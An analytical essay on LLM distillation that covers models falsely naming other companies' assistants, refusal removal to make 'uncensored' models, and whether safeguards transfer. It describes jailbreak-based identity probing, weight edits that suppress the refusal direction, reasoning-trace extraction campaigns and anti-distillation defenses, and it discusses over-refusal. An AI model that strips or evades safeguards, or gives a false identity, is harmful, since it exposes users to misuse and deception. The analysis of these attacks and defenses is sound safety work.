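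To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared how often different models used each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The confused models differed considerably from the models they claimed to be, so they concluded that the false claims were hallucinations, not the result of copying. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Spark, say, isn't ChatGPT under another name, but it doesn't rule out copying, because a student can learn from a teacher's answers and still use a different mix of nouns and verbs. The measure was also unstable, because some pairs of models looked alike on one part of the test data and different on another. Calling the claims hallucinations doesn't explain why so many models name OpenAI.

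Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, drew almost the opposite conclusion from similar behavior and took high rates of identity failure as a sign of more distillation. They used an automated jailbreaking tool that rewrote questions about identity until models gave contradictory answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the strict score counted only answers where the model claimed to be another known model. By that score, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each failed 25% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly ever failed.

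Their own results suggest another reading:

| Model | Strict score, pretrained only (%) | Strict score, trained as an assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8 | 8.2 |

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that pretrained models are more heavily distilled. But assistant training can't undo earlier distillation, and it could cause the drop just by teaching a model its own name. The larger of Meta's two pretrained Llamas also scored higher than V3 or Qwen-Max (the smaller one scored lower), which fits the idea that much of the confusion comes from web text. Distillation also doesn't always lead a model to name the wrong company. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as built by distilling GPT, yet it usually named Microsoft, probably because its developers had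 been careful with the data about its identity.

Lee and colleagues admit that some of the jailbreaks could themselves cause contradictions, because they told the model to play a role. When they counted only answers that named another model without a related keyword in the prompt, V3's score fell from 25% to 7%.

They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's answers resembled a reference model's. The R1-Distill students can be used to check this test because their teacher is known. On mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter student scored 3.78 for similarity to R1, its real teacher, and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. These scores are so close that the test can't be used to identify an unknown teacher.

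*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) found even higher rates of false claims. Krishna and Jain hid questions about identity in stories, pictures and riddles, then asked more directly if a model was evasive. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did. The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A language model gave all the verdicts, and Krishna and Jain checked some by hand and found it had trouble telling direct claims from hedged ones. They describe their evidence as only correlational.

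Their most informative result is how fast the rates of false claims changed. Kimi's fell from 61% in version K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen's from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train both the 3.5 and 3.6 generations of Qwen. If so, Qwen's rate fell sharply while the distillation continued.

Krishna and Jain reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whoever hosts a model. Tests of this kind can't rule out that a host relayed the requests to a different model. Researchers who want to study a model's training should therefore run its weights themselves when they can.

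### Does the writing match the name?

A developer can correct the name a model gives itself with a few training examples, but the model's style is harder to change. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a classifier that attributes texts to GPT, Claude or Gemini. For four public student models whose developers had named the teacher, it attributed 76% to 94% of the texts to the teacher's family. But because it can choose from only three families, it could easily mislabel a student of some other model.

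In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked other models which company's model had written each text, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right about nearly 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude.

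A detector that doesn't recognize a new model may default to a famous one, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where open models' texts were attributed to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to be exceptions. The detectors identified specific habits that these two models shared with Claude, such as dry wit, and found those habits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical comparison of style showed the same shift.

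A model's style also may not match the identity it claims. Kimi K2.5 often gave a false identity in Krishna and Jain's test, but its style was distinctive enough for Fable 5.2 to attribute 93% of its texts to Moonshot. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed most texts from the Kimi K2 models to Claude, but with much less evidence of Claude's habits. Even a close match in style doesn't show that the developer got the text directly from the other company or broke its terms, since a model would learn the same habits from other people's copies of Claude's answers.

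### How much a wrong name proves

It depends on how often models that nobody deliberately distilled would make the same claim. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{not distilled} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{distilled})}{P(\text{not distilled})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{distilled})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{not distilled})}$$

A model's false claim to be another company's assistant is stronger evidence of distillation when other models rarely make the same claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance a company distilled ChatGPT, and that 60% of models distilled from it would call themselves ChatGPT under the same questioning. If 40% of other models would too, the false claim raises the chance to only 60%. If just 5% would, it raises the chance to 92%. In 2024 the web presumably held far more ChatGPT conversations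 than Claude ones, so Qwen-Max calling itself Claude was stronger evidence of distillation than V3 calling itself ChatGPT. Claude appeared in 32% of Qwen-Max's strict failures, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

We can infer even less when a model gives its correct name. Spark now gives the same stock reply to every question about its identity, and that reply doesn't show where its training data came from.

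Whatever the cause, giving a false name is a failure of honesty, and it has practical consequences. A user may follow the wrong company's instructions, as V3's users could have done, or misjudge who is handling confidential files. Li and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine such errors. The number who said they would use the model for education fell from 113 to 43 if it gave a wrong name. About 30% of respondents thought plagiarism was the most likely cause.

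A sentence such as "I am ChatGPT" is easy to find with a keyword search, unlike the traits that pass through lists of numbers. If a student has learned it, the developers either didn't look for such sentences or didn't remove enough of them, so they have little reason to assume that they caught the teacher's subtler faults.

However, removing every example that contains the teacher's name could make the student model less safe. Under jailbreaks, Qwen-Max often refused to play a role and then identified itself as Claude, much as Claude did. Lee and colleagues infer that it had absorbed part of Claude's safety training. A few similar replies are weak evidence for that, but they suggest that an assistant's name and its refusals often occur in the same sentences, so filtering out examples with the name would also remove some refusals.

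## What happens when refusals are deliberately removed from distillation data?

The student usually answers most requests, including harmful ones, because its training data contains few examples of refusing. Developers of open models have removed refusals from training data since 2023 and call the results "uncensored" models.

The practice of removing refusals grew out of distillation. Many open assistants of early 2023 were pretrained models such as LLaMA that developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals and moral warnings. *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, gives an example from the training data for WizardLM, one of these assistants. A user playing a spy wants to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the reply declines to help with espionage. A student trained on enough replies like this would learn to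 refuse harmless requests.

Hartford removed as many refusals as he could find, along with answers he considered biased, and trained LLaMA on the rest using the same method as WizardLM's developers. He adapted his filter from one that others had already written for Vicuna, another student of ChatGPT. He released the results as WizardLM-Uncensored, in sizes from 7 to 30 billion parameters, and later created the Dolphin family, which is still popular. In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury describe a version that had about 93,000 downloads in one month of 2026, but they don't mention removing refusals from its training data.

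Many other developers have trained models on data without refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) identified 161 such datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and 183 models trained on them. Developers used one of the datasets, Capybara, to train 87 models.

### Why it works

A pretrained model has no strong habit of refusing, as the earlier tests of Llama-2 showed. It learns to refuse mostly from later training, so it doesn't develop the habit if a developer leaves refusals out of that training.

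Suppose a dataset contains $n_r$ refusals and $n_a$ ordinary answers to requests of a certain kind, and a filter removes a share $f$ of the refusals. If the student can't tell these requests apart, the loss is lowest when it refuses with probability

$$p(\text{refuse}) = \frac{(1-f)\,n_r}{(1-f)\,n_r + n_a}$$

If a hypothetical dataset has 900 refusals and 100 answers, a student that matches those proportions will refuse 90% of the time. If a filter misses one refusal in ten, the student will still refuse 47% of the time, and if it misses one in a hundred, 8%. Missed refusals may be why a user in *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a Hugging Face discussion of an uncensored model, complained that the model still refused some requests.

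Removing a refusal usually also removes the request that prompted it, so the remaining data may contain few harmful requests. The student then learns to be helpful from ordinary requests and responds to harmful ones the same way.

Removing refusals from the data prevents their transfer from the teacher. Accidental loss is a failure of retention, where the starting model already refuses and training on something else weakens that behavior. This distinction may be less clear for newer pretrained models. Their web data contain many chatbot conversations, presumably including refusals, so they may refuse somewhat more often before any assistant training.

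### From filtering data to editing weights

Filtering is no longer the main way to make an uncensored model. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, more than half of the new uncensored models in early 2026 came from a single automated tool. The tool edits a finished assistant's weights to suppress the refusal direction, rather than training a student on filtered data. Developers' output of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month before the tool's release in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterward.

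The change probably happened largely for convenience, since filtering requires a dataset and a training run, and companies often release an assistant's weights without its training data. The change also means that recent statistics on uncensored models are mostly not about distillation.

10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by other people so that the models would run on home computers. Dolphin still appears in 30% of the 1,643 programs built on these models that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama, a catalog from which users can install a model with one command.

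### R1 1776

To remove Chinese political censorship from DeepSeek-R1, the AI search company Perplexity trained the model to answer questions it had been avoiding. Leaving those subjects out of further training would not reliably have changed R1's behavior. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Perplexity didn't disclose where the new answers came from, but if another model wrote them, this was distillation.

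Perplexity announced the result, R1 1776, in February 2025 and released its weights, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. On its model page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports testing the model for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human and model judges. It also reports that the model matched R1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The page lists 57,030 downloads in one month of 2025 and 11 models that others had fine-tuned from R1 1776.

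Perplexity reports no test on harmful requests there, although it had good reason to run one. It chose its questions because R1 avoided them, and Wang and colleagues found that a model that learns to answer questions it used to refuse can also become more compliant with harmful requests.

The censorship may not have gone completely, either. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama. It resisted censorship at full precision, but a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Perhaps the training had suppressed the censorship without removing it, and rounding the weights was enough to bring it back. Anyone who publishes a compressed copy of a retrained model should therefore repeat the tests on that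 copy.

### How often do uncensored models refuse?

Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models made by each of four methods and sent 55 harmful requests to these models and to the models they were made from. The table shows how often the answers contained no known refusal phrase, and how harmful GPT-4o judged them on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | No refusal, before (%) | No refusal, after (%) | Harm score, before | Harm score, after |
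|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20.61 | 77.58 | 1.71 | 4.43 |
| Editing the refusal direction | 12.51 | 68.03 | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| Merging the weights of several models | 62.46 | 65.82 | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| Compression | 71.90 | 68.11 | 4.47 | 4.39 |

Editing the refusal direction and training had similarly large effects, but the first row combines models trained on filtered data with models trained on openly toxic data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals. Before that training, the models also refused nearly 80% of the requests, so most of them must already have been assistants. Hartford's method instead starts from a pretrained model, which would have had few refusals to remove.

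WizardLM and WizardLM-Uncensored would make a much better comparison, because they share a starting model and training method and differ mainly in the filtered examples. Hartford describes his version as much more compliant, but his essay gives no refusal rates.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 uncensored models, most of them with edited weights, on 50 unsafe prompts. The uncensored models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for five ordinary models. Some prompts counted as unsafe because they concern topics Chinese law restricts, such as social stability, and the ordinary models often answered those too.

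Among the five ordinary models, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. DeepSeek had started from a pretrained model and trained it mostly on mathematics and code, without setting out to make it uncensored. A student can evidently end up with weak refusals simply because its developers included too few refusals in the training data.

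Both studies used only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether uncensored models over-refuse less, which is one of the main benefits their developers claim. The closest evidence comes from Nous Research's Hermes 4, a model family designed to refuse less. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models often refuse. Higher scores mean fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning and 43.2 without, compared with 17.67 for GPT-4o and 11.34 for GPT-5. Because the benchmark doesn't separate harmless prompts from harmful ones, Hermes 4's higher scores could reflect less over-refusal, less safety or both.

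There is also little evidence on how removing safeguards affects a model's abilities. Sokhansanj argues that it reduces them only slightly, but bases this on the small share of failed or nonsensical answers, which was 3.2% for the uncensored models and zero for the others. This shows that the uncensored models can still write coherent text, but they could have become worse at other tasks, such as mathematics. Perplexity's benchmark results are better evidence, though they cover only one model.

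### The case for removing refusals

Hartford agrees that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a bomb. But he thinks that when people run a model on their own computers, they should decide what it does, as with a toaster or a car. He also objects that refusals get in the way of research, curiosity, and legitimate work such as writing a novel with murderous characters.

Hartford's political argument is that ChatGPT reflects American popular culture and has a liberal bias, and that a student model shouldn't have to adopt either. He thinks other countries, religions and political parties should be able to have their own models. The censorship in R1 makes this harder to dismiss, since few people outside China would want an assistant to inherit the Chinese government's positions. But the developer who filters the data also makes political choices. A reader of Hartford's essay pointed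 out that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but removing "biased" answers may only replace the teacher's bias with the developer's. Perplexity calls R1 1776 unbiased, but outsiders can't easily check this without knowing who wrote the new answers it was trained on.

Hartford also wants a neutral base to which others can add their own safety rules. Dolphin's developers similarly argue that businesses should set a model's rules themselves. They add that companies such as OpenAI can change their models without warning and see everything a customer types. Those two complaints are reasons to use downloadable weights, but not to remove refusals, because an ordinary open model offers the same stability and privacy.

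### The case against

The most obvious objection is that people will use these models to do harm. An NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) describes a demonstration in which members of the US House of Representatives were shown models with edited weights. Afterward, Representative Andy Ogles warned that people could use such models to build weapons of mass destruction. In the same story, published by WNYC as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. The claim doesn't show that the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere. Better evidence is difficult to get because the models run on people's own computers, where developers can't see the requests.

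Surveys of the programs built on these models differ widely on how many are malicious. 10a Labs classed 25% of the GitHub programs as explicitly malicious, but its definition covers hacking, fraud and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, and a language model classified the programs without human checks. Lin and colleagues had people review 229 such programs and judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all for sexual or otherwise offensive role-play and stories. But they also found that 10 of 52 commercial websites using uncensored models offered help with hacking or malicious code.

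Responsibility for the harm is also unclear. Hartford and Dolphin's other developers say the user is responsible, as with a knife. That argument is strongest when the user chose the model and knows what it is. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, ran two Dolphin models under different names, so its customers couldn't easily tell what they were using. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, which the company has begun to remove. Hartford's exception for public chatbots seems to cover such a service, but he can't enforce it once he has released the weights. Hugging Face can't easily enforce it either. According to 10a Labs, a person who had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from the site, but copies of the models remained available elsewhere.

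The comparison with a knife is weakest when the person at risk is the user, because someone in a crisis may be unable to take the responsibility that Dolphin's developers assign to users. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant, 404 Media objected in the headline of *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI* that such a model would tell people how to kill themselves.

Developers can remove only some of a teacher's refusals from distillation data. RefusalBench rewards a model for answering in 29 of its categories but for refusing in the other three, which are harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. A developer could filter distillation data in the same way, removing refusals like the one about the spy's message and keeping those that protect people from serious harm. The formula above suggests that the student would learn the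 remaining refusals only if they were common enough in the data.

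## Do a developer's safeguards survive when an outsider distills its model?

Safeguards that run outside the model don't survive distillation, because they stay on the developer's servers. Refusals trained into the model can survive, but only if the outsider collects examples of refusals and keeps those examples in the training data. An outsider who wants a better coding model has little reason to do either.

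The question has become political because of unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains on the output of another company's model against its terms of service. American AI companies call this a safety problem as well as a commercial one. They say a student lacks the account checks, filters and monitoring that protect its teacher, and doesn't reliably learn the teacher's refusals. The first claim is true of any student, but the second is less certain. Many open assistants of early 2023 were trained on ChatGPT's answers without OpenAI's help, and they picked up so many of its refusals that Hartford and others wrote filters to remove them.

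### What the companies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. They got access through resellers, and some tried to make Claude write out reasoning that it doesn't normally show.

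By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies and reporting much larger numbers. The table gives its counts for the five companies it measured. The last column is each total divided by the length of the period, counting "between May and July" as three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
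| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research. But a student model needs far fewer examples than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models on about 800,000 examples, which Alibaba could match by keeping about one exchange in 190.

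OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun by the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

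Anthropic has described the effect on safety in three different ways. In February it wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that companies had released distilled models without proportionate safeguards. The October claim is the easiest to defend, because it describes what companies did and could be true even if refusals can be copied. If the September claim covers trained-in refusals, the ChatGPT imitators of 2023 are a counterexample. The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position in a brief on adversarial distillation, published the same day as Anthropic's February post. The brief says that distilled coding models have learned "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training, but it reports no experiment.

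Whether refusals transfer depends largely on what the distiller asks the teacher for. In one of Anthropic's February examples, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek used a teacher without Chinese censorship to make its own models more censored. A company that wanted Claude's refusals could collect them just as deliberately.

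A company distilling Claude might also collect some refusals by accident. If one exchange in 10,000 contained a refusal, 151 million exchanges would include about 15,000. According to the formula in the discussion of uncensored models, a student would learn from them if most of the responses it saw to dangerous requests were refusals. But a company that keeps only successful solutions will probably discard the refusals along with Claude's other failures to complete a task.

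The teacher's filters can also affect the student indirectly, by limiting what the outsider can collect. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, its most capable generally available model, and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. So Fable's safeguards protected against misuse of its skills through a student, but only until Zhipu found another teacher.

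### What the companies tested

Anthropic's most serious claim, which it says comes from its own research, is that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the training data contain little on either subject. This is plausible, since better general reasoning should help with most technical problems. But Anthropic's September report doesn't name the teacher or the student, describe the data or the tests, or give any scores. It also doesn't mention a control student trained on the same number of reasoning examples from another source, so readers can't tell how much of the gain depended on using a leading model as the teacher.

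Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that refusals failed to transfer. The chance that a dangerous request gets a useful answer is

$$P(\text{useful answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{useful} \mid \text{answers})$$

Suppose a starting model answers 40% of dangerous requests, and a tenth of those answers are useful. It then gives useful help on 4% of dangerous requests. If distillation leaves the model just as willing to answer but makes half of its answers useful, that figure rises to 20%. The student gives useful help five times as often, even though its attack success rate is still 40%. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this in DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, whose unsafe answers were more helpful than its starting model's.

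In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, OpenAI argues that protecting the exact traces of a model's hidden reasoning matters for cybersecurity. O'Shei (2026) summarizes OpenAI's experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students that learned from the teacher's exact traces did better than students that learned from summaries.

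The comparison is useful because both sets of data came from the same teacher's reasoning, and it supports OpenAI's decision to hide the traces. O'Shei's account doesn't give the size of the difference, though, and a small difference would matter much less to a company deciding whether to steal traces or make do with summaries. Like Anthropic's research, the comparison measured the students' capabilities but not their refusals.

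### What outsiders found

Independent testers have examined several models from the accused companies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found they lagged behind American ones on security. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues reported low refusal rates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released a newer model, Kimi K3, in July, and US agencies later alleged that the company had trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

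K3 did not refuse to help with cyberattacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

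| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that the model exploited to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | up to 7 of 10 |

The results fit the companies' claim about filters well, but they are poor evidence that Claude's trained-in refusals failed to pass to K3. UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' system safeguards for these tests, to reduce refusals and measure what the models could do. With these off, the American models also carried out the attacks, and got further than K3. For this kind of task, much of their protection seems to come from outside the weights, so K3 may have had few refusals to learn.

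Low refusal rates have other possible causes too. Moonshot may have done little safety training, or it may have trained K3 to refuse and then weakened those refusals with more training on code. DeepSeek's censorship suggests that the developer's own choices matter. Claude and GPT don't ordinarily follow the Chinese government's line on politics, so a student model that does must have learned to elsewhere. If DeepSeek can make its models avoid political subjects, it can presumably also make them refuse to help with weapons. A lack of such refusals would therefore partly reflect how much effort DeepSeek put into them, whatever its models learned from American teachers.

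*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares K3 hosted by Moonshot, with its filter and reasoning on, to K3 hosted by another company, with no filter and reasoning off. Because both the filter and the reasoning changed, the comparison can't separate the safety of the weights from the effect of the filter. Reasoning alone can make a large difference, and Qwen3-235B did much worse on harmful prompts when it reasoned first. Running the downloaded weights with reasoning on and no filter would show what the filter contributes.

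The maker of crow-9b openly says it was trained on Claude's outputs, but the test of its refusals used only three prompts, too few to show whether Claude's safeguards survived. Even if all three answers were harmful, the model's true rate of harmful answers could be as low as 44%, and if none were, it could be as high as 56%. People sometimes cite Jahan and Sun's medical student model as proof that outsiders lose a teacher's safety, but that model learned from an unsafe teacher.

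Anthropic could answer this question more easily than anyone, because it can run Claude without filters and has evidently distilled its own models for research. It could publish attack success rates on the same prompts for unfiltered Claude, the student model before and after distillation, and a control student. Outsiders could then see which refusals had transferred.

### How much do the accused companies owe to distillation?

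In a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 models came out later, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, which could explain part of the list, but it can't have used all 12 models to train the original R1.

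In response to Anthropic's February accusations, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by a researcher who builds open models, questions how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. There is some reason for doubt, at least in DeepSeek's case, because the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February amount to less than a fifth of the data DeepSeek used for its own small students. The September figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is harder to dismiss.

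*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking. Yet Anthropic had said it had seen no attempt to distill Mythos, which isn't open to the general public. If GLM-5.3 is that good, Zhipu must have relied on weaker teachers and a good deal of its own work, probably including reinforcement learning. In that case, better protection of Claude might have delayed GLM-5.3 but wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

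The accusers also have a commercial interest. A student model that does most of what Claude does at a lower price takes customers from Anthropic, regardless of which requests it refuses. Anthropic also cites distillation when arguing for limits on selling advanced chips to China. It says Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, so that progress doesn't show the limits have failed. This argument is stronger the more important distillation is. These interests don't make the counts false, but they are a good reason to want the underlying evidence.

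Distillation is also common in the United States. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, the Allen Institute's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models, and xAI distilled OpenAI's models. The newsletter calls distilling closed models a long-standing gray area. Critics also find developers' complaints about distillation hypocritical. The essay *distilling the arguments down* compares these complaints to those of authors and publishers whose work AI companies used without permission to build competing products.

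The accused companies have said little in public. The Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

A student model's safety depends little on whether the distillation was unfair. Nvidia could learn from open Chinese models without secret accounts, but it still had to decide which refusals to teach Nemotron. An unauthorized distiller faces the same decision. Permission matters mainly because a cooperating developer could supply safety examples and test the student.

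### What the defenses achieve

Developers can try to stop outsiders from collecting data or make the data less useful. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks suspicious requests, and can require users to prove who they are. It also shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI checks for leaked reasoning in what its models send to other software, and discards earlier reasoning when someone edits the conversation that produced it.

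In October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens collected by distillers by 90% to 99% (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). But Anthropic can only count distillation that it recognizes, so the count would also fall if some distillers had learned to look like ordinary customers.

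When OpenAI attacked its own models to measure its progress, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company sent 3 million requests a day, about what Anthropic says Alibaba sent at its peak, it could collect 800,000 traces in half a day at the old rate. At the new rate, that would take more than four months, which would give OpenAI more time to notice.

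That estimate assumes every attempt has the same chance of working. The 0.2% is an average over OpenAI's internal tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. For $m$ methods of attack with success rates $s_1, \dots, s_m$, tested equally often, the average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

but an attacker will use whichever method has the highest $s_j$. If one method in 500 always worked and the others never did, the average would be 0.2% and the attacker would succeed every time. Anthropic describes a company that did much the same search, trying thousands of variations and then using the few that worked on a larger scale. OpenAI's figure would be more reassuring with the success rate of the best attack beside it.

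Outsiders can also get data without contacting the developer. Anthropic says SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from vendors, and Martindale considers this route harder to stop than direct collection. Account checks don't protect conversations that legitimate users have already had. Showing users summaries instead of the model's full reasoning does help, because the resold conversations then contain only the summaries.

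A more aggressive defense is to make the teacher's text bad for students. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this while keeping most of the teacher's answers correct. Write $q(a \mid c)$ for the teacher's probability of token $a$ after text $c$, and let $\ell$ be the loss of a stand-in student, with weights $\theta$ and probabilities $p_\theta$, on the task the developer wants to protect. Leaving out a temperature setting, the teacher picks its next token with probability

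$$\tilde{q}(a \mid c) \propto q(a \mid c)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(a)}, \qquad \Delta(a) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid c)$$

A student that trains on token $a$ moves its weights in the direction of $\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid c)$. If $\Delta(a)$ is positive, that step makes the student worse at the task, so the method chooses such tokens more often, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it favors them. The developer doesn't know which student an outsider will train and has to hope that the stand-in is similar enough to it.

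In one example from a talk on the work, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, the teacher still solved 80% of the problems, while students trained on its text scored about 45%, down from 62%. The text mostly read normally but contained oddities, such as bits of computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that someone could write filters to get around the defense. Such students' refusals are also worth checking, because a defense that damages a student's mathematics might damage its safety training too.

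### What they cost other users

Any defense that blocks suspicious requests will sometimes block innocent ones. Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At 0.1%, a business sending 10,000 legitimate requests a day would have about ten blocked, and Anthropic may still charge for them. This is a nuisance for most customers but a bigger problem for professional model testers, who, like distillers, send many similar prompts and ask models to explain their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every collection method it describes has harmless uses.

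Hiding the reasoning also creates a safety risk. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an AI agent is doing. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. If users can't see it, an agent may do more damage before anyone steps in. Developers can still monitor the full reasoning, but they know less than the user about what the agent was supposed to do.

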